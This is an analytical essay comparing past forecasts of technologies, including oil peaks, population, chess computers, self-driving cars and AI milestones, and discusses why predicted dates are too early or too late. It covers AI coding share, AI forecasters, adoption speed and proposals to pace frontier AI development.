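| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
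| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median respondent had predicted a higher FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 than Todd later predicted for the end of 2026.

Their revenue forecast was much worse, even though it covered only a year. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months old, while the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even with the right starting figure, a forecast of tripling would have been too low, at $19.2 billion.

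Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey and published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January that year. But a month later she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that the ones about software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

### Whose code is 90% AI?

When company leaders say something will happen in six months, Todd suggests expecting it in six to eighteen. Dario Amodei's best-known forecast is a good test of this rule. In March 2025 he said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve.

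In the transcript of CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei talks about programming in general, without naming a company. He also said human programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure, so he wasn't predicting that they would be out of work within a year.

John Gruber saved the forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months, and expected to laugh at it a year later. But in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), he guessed that AI might well be generating 90% of new lines by March 2026, half a year after the forecast's deadline. He could only guess, because nobody counts all the world's code.

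Better figures are available for Anthropic's own code. In October 2025 Amodei said the forecast was "absolutely true" within the company, then qualified this to "many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the AI-written share of code merged into a shared codebase nearer 50%. Including scripts that people ran once and threw away would have brought the share closer to 90%.

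By June 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's merged production code, according to *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026). In September it wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's codebase, according to a filing for Anthropic's planned share sale, reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) ("Anthropic discloses that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026").

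On the most generous reading, Amodei's forecast came true at his own company about eighteen months after he made it, a year past its deadline. This is at the slow end of Todd's rule. Redwood Research had expected it to take 9 to 15 months, which also seems to have been slightly too short.

The milestone meant less than it sounds. The filing also shows that each engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) calls this a 45-fold rise in productivity, but more code isn't the same as more useful work, and AI makes low-value code very easy to produce. If an engineer spends 40% of the day writing code and AI takes over 90% of that, the same work takes 64% of the time, so the engineer is about 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of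 its AI research and development, reported in Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026), is probably a better guide to how much of the job AI has taken over.

### What company leaders gain from early dates

Leaders of AI companies need investors, customers and recruits to believe that AI will improve quickly. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company and some existing shareholders offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion, nearly all of it for the company. Redwood Research argues that Amodei also had an incentive to make his forecast look true afterwards, and criticises him more for that than for the forecast itself.

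AI company leaders' forecasts can be right even though they have an incentive to exaggerate, because they see models months before the public does and can push their own staff to use AI for coding. Misleading investors is riskier for them in a share filing than in an interview, so the September figure deserves more trust than Amodei's remark of October 2025.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher than Todd. It tracks twelve prominent predictions and had settled five by August 2026. Only one of those five, the olympiad gold medal, was correct. The misses include Amodei's 90% forecast, Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

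The two verdicts differ partly because the ledger is a selection of the boldest predictions, and partly because it scores a forecast that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true. That is the right way to score a date, but someone who dismissed Amodei's forecast altogether in September 2025 would have been badly surprised a year later. Musk's robotaxi dates, by contrast, slipped for much longer.

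Amodei told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. An error of that size would be small for an AGI forecast, but it is several times the length of a forecast that looks three to six months ahead.

### Output and employment

Another miss in the ledger is a 2016 forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training for the job. The ledger's grade is based on employment, and the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Employment growth is a fair test of his career advice but not of his claim that AI would outperform radiologists, because a hospital can use a program that reads scans well and still need more radiologists.

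Forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on output and jobs by now have done well. They include Todd and most of the people who underestimated AI's abilities.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate near the bottom of its range for the past two years. If AI were already transforming most work, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% that quarter, but some of that growth was spending on building data centres rather than output that AI made possible.

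AI may well be making it harder for some young people to start a career, but the effect is far smaller than transformative AI implies. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, at Stanford, found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread job losses. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but saw no clear drop in total employment. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

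Fast-growing revenue at AI companies is compatible with all this. The $100 billion in Todd's table equals only about 0.3% of American output.

It's harder to tell whether the forecasters who expected little change understood something about the economy, because anyone who always predicts that next year will resemble this one will be right until a large change happens. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy*, reports that in spring 2026 about 80% of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public expected the world to look much the same at the end of 2030. Some of them may have good reasons to expect slow adoption, while others may find large changes hard to picture, and their success so far doesn't show which forecasters are which. Economists are uneasy about how little they know. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We are driving in the fog'*, describes an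 appeal by more than 200 of them for urgent work on AI's effects.

Politics and culture have been harder to predict than capabilities. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then work as agents. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that most of Kokotajlo's technical predictions held up, but most of his political and cultural ones did not. He had expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological camps. Forecasters can often extrapolate technical progress from past trends, but they have no comparable trend for how voters will react.

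### AI systems as forecasters

In 2026 AI became good at forecasting too. An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary model such as Claude or ChatGPT inside a program that makes it research a question step by step. In July, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) estimated that the best of them would score about 31 on the forecasting site Metaculus, against 36 for top professionals. By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported that they equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary questions.

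That result applies mainly to short-range questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that ForecastBench, one of the main tests, includes questions from a week to ten years ahead. But the questions resolved so far are mostly short-range and on topics with plenty of data, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to emphasise this, but nobody can yet score a ten-year forecast made by a 2026 model. Testing such a model on old questions doesn't solve the problem, because its training data may contain the answers.

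Some of the AI models' skill may also come from copying market prices, because ForecastBench can show them the current price on questions taken from prediction markets. *The copier line* analysed 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the price alone, and that none was reliably better. One model's forecasts almost exactly matched the prices it had seen. A model forecasting the date of transformative AI has no well-tested price to copy.

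Alexander asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance. A rival company's AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could share a mistake, and the answer won't be known until 2040. FutureSearch's explanation also described halving the rate without a boost from transformative AI as an extraordinarily high bar, so its forecast about colds depends on a forecast about AI.

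AI systems seem no better than people at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In November, a mathematician and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Alexander's contacts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought that AI was also still worse than the best humans at conditional questions, such as how likely one event is if another happens first. Long-range forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive involve such questions, because the date depends on conditions such as whether governments slow AI down or computing power keeps growing.

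Forecasters with good short-range records may not give the best long-range dates. In AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the first questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about the risks of the coming century. The tournament's next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

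## What the cases share and where they differ

Some forecasts in the nine cases were decades too early, some were decades too late, and a few were about right. The table gives one or two typical forecasts from each case.

| Case | What was right | Date given | Outcome | Too early or too late | Main cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World oil peak (Hubbert, 1956) | Oil is finite | About 2000 | Production still growing in 2016 | Too early | Recoverable oil grew with prices and technology |
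| Spread of technologies | Gas and solar power would grow | Gas overtakes oil around 2000; 244 gigawatts of solar by 2030 | Oil still ahead; solar got there in 2016 | Too early; 14 years too late | Wrong growth rates |
| World population (von Foerster, 1960) | Growth had sped up for two thousand years | Infinite in November 2026 | 8.3 billion | Too early, for an impossible event | Families became smaller |
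| First AI researchers | A computer would be chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early | No measure of the work left |
| Self-driving cars | Cars would carry the public with no driver | 2017 to 2021 | 2020 in part of Phoenix; not yet in cars people can buy | Mostly too early | Rare situations |
| Surveys of AI researchers | AI would solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | About 2054 | 2026 | 28 years too late | Waits chosen by feel |
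| Biological Anchors | More computation would produce better AI | About 2050 | Effective compute grew much faster than expected | Can't be scored yet, probably too late | Algorithmic progress set too low |
| AI 2027 | AI would speed up AI research | 2027 as a most likely year, medians from 2028 to 2033 | Research has sped up; no Superhuman AI Researcher yet | Can't be scored yet | Unknown threshold and feedback |
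| Short-range AI forecasts | AI would keep improving | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 | At least a year too late | The trend had sped up |

### What ignorance costs in years

Several of these dates came from the threshold calculation, which divides the distance to a milestone by the speed of a trend. Let G be the gap in orders of magnitude and g the growth in orders of magnitude a year, so that the wait is G/g. Let σ_G and σ_g be the typical errors in the two estimates. If the errors are independent and fairly small, then

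variance of the date ≈ (σ_G / g)² + (G·σ_g / g²)²

The square root of the variance is the typical error in years. The first term comes from not knowing the threshold and the second from not knowing the growth rate. The second term contains g² because a slow trend makes the wait longer, which gives an error in the growth rate more time to add up.

In Cotra's forecast, an uncertainty of three orders of magnitude in the required computation makes the arrival date uncertain by 3 / log₁₀(3.6) = 5.4 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the rate Alexander attributed to her. At the 10.7-fold rate measured later, the uncertainty is only 2.9 years. The next table uses a gap of twelve orders of magnitude and assumes, for illustration, that the yearly growth factor could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5.

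| Growth a year | Error from the threshold | Error from the growth rate | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 5.4 years | 6.8 years | 8.7 years |
| 10.7-fold | 2.9 years | 2.0 years | 3.5 years |

The growth rate matters more than the threshold when the wait is longer than σ_G/σ_g, which is 17 years here. Cotra's milestone was about thirty years away, so she had more to gain from studying growth rates. *AI 2027* put its milestones only a few years away. If feedback is left aside, the threshold matters more for these.

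A thousandfold error in the AI threshold shifts the forecast date less than a twofold error in the amount of oil did, because the quantities AI forecasters follow grow so fast. On the curve that Jones and Willms fitted, twice as much oil delays the peak by 12 years. AI forecasters can therefore know far less about their threshold than oil forecasters did about theirs and still get closer to the right date.

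The formula exaggerates how far large errors in the growth rate move the date. For the correction from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold, it gives a shift of 18 years, but the actual shift is 10. It also assumes that the growth rate stays constant until the milestone, but the rate changed in most of the nine cases.

### Old causes and new ones

Most of the causes predate AI. Forecasters misjudged growth rates for solar panels as well as for algorithms. Trends in population changed direction or speed after the 1960s, as did trends in American oil production after 2008 and in AI after 2024. Milestones had several meanings, so people can argue about whether American oil production "peaked" in 1970, as they do about whether self-driving cars have arrived. People's decisions also moved the dates, as when parents had fewer children or regulators suspended a permit.

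Feedback also caused timing errors in older forecasts, but it works differently in AI. In oil, it delays the peak because scarcity raises the price, which leads producers to extract more and consumers to use less. Von Foerster's loop, in which people and inventions increased each other, took a generation to complete and stopped when families got smaller. An AI that helps to build its successor can complete such a loop in months, and each cycle brings the next milestone closer. A forecaster who leaves out feedback will therefore tend to predict the oil peak too early and transformative AI too late.

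AI differs most from the other cases in its threshold. Hubbert's threshold was half of the recoverable oil. He had the wrong number of barrels, but everyone agreed that barrels were the right unit. Forecasters of transformative AI have tried setting the threshold by the computing power of a brain, the computation used in training, the length of tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and the revenue of AI companies. Nobody has shown that any level of these measures is enough for transformative AI.

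The difficulty of eliminating the last occasional failures has no real equivalent in oil or colour television. Such a failure in a driverless taxi can kill someone rather than just annoy a viewer. Any machine that people leave unsupervised has this problem, and AI has it across a very wide range of work.

A milestone such as "every task" makes the forecasting error worse, because AI doesn't reach it until it can do the hardest task. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, and AI has a 90% chance of being able to do each one by 2035. If the chances are independent, the probability that AI can do all ten by then is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If a single general model does all the tasks, it will tend to become capable of them at around the same time, and the probability could be close to 90%. Much of the disagreement about when transformative AI will arrive is about which of these descriptions is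 closer to the truth.

### Adding years to every forecast

A popular remedy for overconfident dates is to add some years to all of them. The next table adds ten years to each of six forecasts whose outcomes are fairly clear.

| Forecast | Date given | Outcome | Error | Error with ten years added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess champion (Simon and Newell) | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early | 20 years too early |
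| American oil peak (Hubbert's higher estimate) | 1970 | 1970 | None | 10 years too late |
| Robot cars for the public (Brin) | 2017 | 2020, in one city | 3 years too early | 7 years too late |
| 90% of code written by AI (Amodei) | September 2025 | September 2026, at Anthropic | 1 year too early | 9 years too late |
| 244 gigawatts of solar power (IEA scenario) | 2030 | 2016 | 14 years too late | 24 years too late |
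| A long-standing mathematical problem (survey) | 2054 | 2026 | 28 years too late | 38 years too late |

The correction improves the chess forecast but makes the other five worse, and the average miss rises from about 13 years to 18. It would also have helped Hubbert's world forecast. These six forecasts are not a fair sample, and a different six could favour the correction, but they are enough to show that it isn't safe to rely on.

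Adding a decade to forecasts to correct for past errors would have been especially harmful in AI after 2020. Until then, the best-known errors were predicted dates that proved too early, such as Simon's and Musk's. That correction would have moved Cotra's 2050 to 2060, but most of the evidence since has favoured an earlier date.

A narrower rule, adding time only to a company's date for its own product, works better. It would have made Brin's, Musk's and Amodei's forecasts more accurate, though adding ten years would be far too much for Brin's and Amodei's. Todd's advice is to expect something promised in six months to take six to eighteen, which is about the right adjustment for promises that short.

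### Studies of old technology forecasts

Nine cases can't establish how often forecasters correctly predict an event but misjudge its date. A few researchers have tried to find out by scoring large collections of old forecasts.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon (how many years ahead the forecast looks) made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Events predicted by expert-based methods were the most likely to happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, gave the most accurate dates.

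Part of that contrast is unavoidable, because an undated claim can still come true after a dated one would have been proved wrong. Forecasters also use trends mostly for things they can measure, and the timing of those things may be easier to predict by any method.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the predicted wait on either side, so a ten-year forecast had to come true between year seven and year thirteen. About 38 or 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of longer ones did, even though longer forecasts had wider windows. Hubbert's forecast of an American oil peak in 1970 passes this test. Simon's chess forecast fails it, as does Amodei's, which had a window of less than two months on either side. Cotra's central date would pass if transformative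 AI arrived between 2041 and 2059.

The same team, at the consultancy Tauri Group, extended the work for the US Department of Defense in 2012. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes how analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and judged 2,092 of them specific enough to assess. They could check only 1,055 of those, so the accuracy of about half the usable forecasts is unknown. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than random guessing. But the analysts could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate, and concluded that accuracy depended on chance or on something they had not recorded.

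Kott and Perconti got a much better result from 81 forecasts that five authors made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, and the overall accuracy was "quite high". The scoring rule explains much of the difference. A forecast counted as entirely true if, in 2020 or earlier, any technologically developed country had a tested prototype, a product for sale or a system in experimental use. A weapon that appeared in 2005 would confirm a forecast for 2020, but under Fye and colleagues' rule it would probably be much too early to count. Kott and Perconti tested whether technologies arrived by a deadline, which long-range forecasters seem to predict well. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "it is possible" into a plain prediction, which if anything made the test harder.

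Other, more limited evidence points the same way. One study that Kott and Perconti review scored 18 predictions from 1981 about whether certain developments in mental health care would happen by 2011. Thirteen were right, a result that someone tossing a coin would match or beat about 5% of the time.

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they called "very likely" in the last third of the century. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those about computers and communication were right. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others, but could not explain why. One possible reason is that computing power grew unusually steadily, though this would help forecasters predict how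 fast computers would become more than what they would be able to do.

None of this evidence is strong. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found that many old forecasts were too vague to judge, or that the facts needed to judge them were hard to find. He thought the studies by Fye, Kott and Albright had many of the same problems. Scorers can also disagree about how accurate futurists have been overall. Karnofsky commissioned a review of predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and titled his article about it *The track record of futurists seems fine*. The programmer Dan Luu examined futurists' predictions in detail and judged their record quite bad, according to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*.

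Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts in their sample were as likely to overestimate the wait as to underestimate it, which is relevant to the idea of adding years to a forecast.

### Slow adoption

Some of the strongest arguments for late dates concern what happens after very capable AI exists, which none of the nine cases tests. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made the best-known of these arguments in a 2025 essay. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

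*AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as important in the way that electricity and the internet are, since it counts those as normal technologies too. Its argument, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out in detail, divides progress into four steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt the products, and organisations, laws and habits change to suit them. Each step depends on the one before, but the early steps also need lessons from the later ones, so invention can't run far ahead of use.

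Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. A self-driving car can learn some things only on real roads, where mistakes are dangerous, so the same cycle of trying and improving has taken about two decades. They expect much valuable work to resemble driving. Companies keep some of the necessary knowledge secret and never write down the rest. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, which nobody should rush.

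They also think that test scores overstate what AI can do. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers on the American bar exam, but the exam tests memory of the law more than the work lawyers do. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

The figures on early use support them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. From this, the same study estimated a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. An hour of use was therefore worth about a quarter of an hour of extra work. If people used AI in every working hour with the same benefit, productivity would rise by about 25%. That would be an enormous gain, but far short of an industrial revolution, which would require AI to do much more in each hour or to work without people.

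Most replies rely on this last possibility. Firms had to reorganise around electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI might fit itself into a firm as a new employee does. Second Thoughts adds that a few companies or countries could adopt AI quickly and outcompete the rest. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that benchmarks can mislead and that adoption is often slow, but denies that these make AI comparable to earlier technologies. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further, predicting that within two to ten years AI will improve itself until it can do what Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible.

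The replies make a good case that adoption *could* be fast, but they are less convincing as evidence that it will be, because they rely on an AI that doesn't exist yet. Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about what AI will never do have the same weakness. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, but by November 2026 AI forecasters already equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary short-range questions. Their argument about adoption doesn't depend on such limits and has held up better.

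Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a technology's social effects emerge from how people use it and are hard to predict from the technology itself. Their examples are AI companions, which surprised most observers, and election manipulation, which many people expected soon but which had not happened when they wrote. They consider even the next three to five years hard to foresee. If they are right, their own estimate of "decades" is also a rough guess.

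Uncertainty about adoption can easily outweigh all the other uncertainty in a forecast. Suppose a forecaster knows the date of a capability to within 3.5 years, as in the faster row of the error table, and thinks its economic effects will follow 20 to 40 years later, as they did with electricity in American factories. If that range amounts to a typical error of ten years, the combined error is √(3.5² + 10²) = 10.6 years. Halving the error in the capability date would reduce the total only to 10.2 years. Better measurements of the models may therefore do very little to improve a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, as opposed to when models will gain some ability.

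### Bottlenecks

In 2025, Ege Erdil, an AI researcher then at Epoch AI, gave a more quantitative argument for late dates. His median estimate was that AI able to do all the work people can do remotely was about 20 years away, and he put the chance of it arriving within ten years at around 30%.

Erdil started from revenue, because he thought it measured AI's usefulness better than any benchmark. He estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year in wages for work that people could do remotely, and used this as his threshold. Revenue at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would reach that threshold in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same rate. But fast growth usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, adjusted for inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000. Erdil expected the growth rate of AI revenue to fall by about 30% with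 each doubling.

A simple version shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year.

| What happens to growth | Years for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time, as *AI 2027*'s first model allowed | 5.2 |
| Constant | 7 |
| Growth falls by 30% with each doubling | 26 |

Nobody could tell the three rows apart after only the first doubling, and it would still be hard after the second. Fitted S-curves have the same problem, but the stakes here are much higher.

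OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue more than tripled in the first seven months of 2026. This continued growth counts somewhat against Erdil, but his general point about fast-growing industries still holds, and the internet boom also looked unstoppable until 2000. A better objection is that Nvidia's revenue measures companies' spending on AI, which could grow for years without replacing much labour.

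Erdil also doubted that AI would speed up its own development as much as *AI 2027* assumed. Research needs computation for experiments and real-world data as well as clever researchers. If AI supplies only the researchers, the other two become *bottlenecks* that limit progress however much research labour there is. He gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for several months without much more hardware, though he admitted that his arguments for this were "not very strong". METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic makes the tightest kind of bottleneck unlikely, but it is far below tenfold.

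Erdil's last argument was about the speed and cost of AI workers. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at long research tasks. He expected the advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on work that human brains do well. He concluded that AI would need about as much computation as the brains it replaced, and calculated that in 20 years $10 trillion a year could buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains on Earth combined.

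Moravec's forecast went wrong by relying on this kind of threshold. The threshold could be several orders of magnitude too high or too low, though on a trend this fast, such an error would move the date by years rather than centuries. Erdil's stronger evidence was that a top AI chip earned about $10,000 a year in 2025, close to the world's average output per person, and that this figure had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release even though models had become much better.

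### Deliberate delay

A forecast can also fail because people take it seriously. Vanston observes in *Better forecasts* that the best forecasts often don't come true, because decision makers act to prevent what the forecasters warned about. By 2026 this had become a practical question for AI. In July of that year, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean moderating when developers create AI above a given level of ability, so a pacing policy would deliberately change the date that forecasters are trying to predict.

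On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory. He called a delay of at least six weeks a substantial concession, since American AI companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months.

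The six weeks have much less effect on the date of dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model and got a median delay of two to three days, which he thought was slightly too low. The delay is much shorter than six weeks because the company's other research continues in the meantime.

A *waiting period* has a larger effect in the model. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei also proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates assume that the rule applies the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

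| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than a single wait because every new model has to go through one, but it stays fairly short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The results fit Lifland's well, as one would expect, since they come from the same group's model. That group's forecasts had just moved by years, so these figures are better for comparing measures than for predicting a delay to the day.

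Olle Häggström, who argues for stopping altogether, is contemptuous of Anthropic's offer. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares it to a driver near a cliff in thick fog slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Lifland is more polite but also thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

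An agreement of that kind would affect the date far more than anything Anthropic has announced, but forecasts usually leave it out. Lifland and colleagues assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown" when they forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2027 on that assumption, and a 25% chance to a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%, so the median date moves past 2027 even though the forecaster's beliefs about AI haven't changed.

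If governments agree to a long pause, the 2027 forecast will be void rather than wrong, because its condition will not have been met. This is fair as long as the forecaster stated the condition beforehand. A forecaster could not fairly blame a missed date on a six-week postponement, because the best available model estimates its effect at a few days.

### Biased forecasters or a hard problem

Forecasters were clearly responsible for some of the errors. Simon and Newell predicted that four unrelated tasks would all be achieved within the same ten years, survey respondents changed their dates by decades when the question changed, and company leaders had products to sell. But people also publish and repeat the most striking dates, which makes forecasters as a group look more reckless than they are.

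Forecasters could be biased even though their dates are too early about as often as too late, because groups with opposite biases could balance each other out. In the cases above, people promising their own inventions tended to give dates that were too early, while institutions describing other people's inventions tended to err late. The Tauri Group's failure to predict accuracy is somewhat better evidence that the problem itself is hard. If certain sources or fields had consistent biases, its analysts should have been able to use them to do so. But they didn't record forecasters' incentives, so they could have missed an important one.

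Cotra's case is the clearest example of how hard the date is to forecast. She had no product to sell, and correcting her growth rate moves her date by about ten years. If the typical error is 8.7 years, as in the slower row of the error table, an unbiased forecaster would miss by ten years or more about a quarter of the time. The 8.7 depends on figures chosen for illustration, but they were not extreme, and a miss of this size needs no special explanation.

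Bias is a much better explanation when the same people repeat an error after seeing the result. Musk did this with robotaxis, the IEA with solar power and the oil forecasters with reserves. All of them had the regular feedback that Simon and Cotra lacked, and so deserve more of the blame for their dates.
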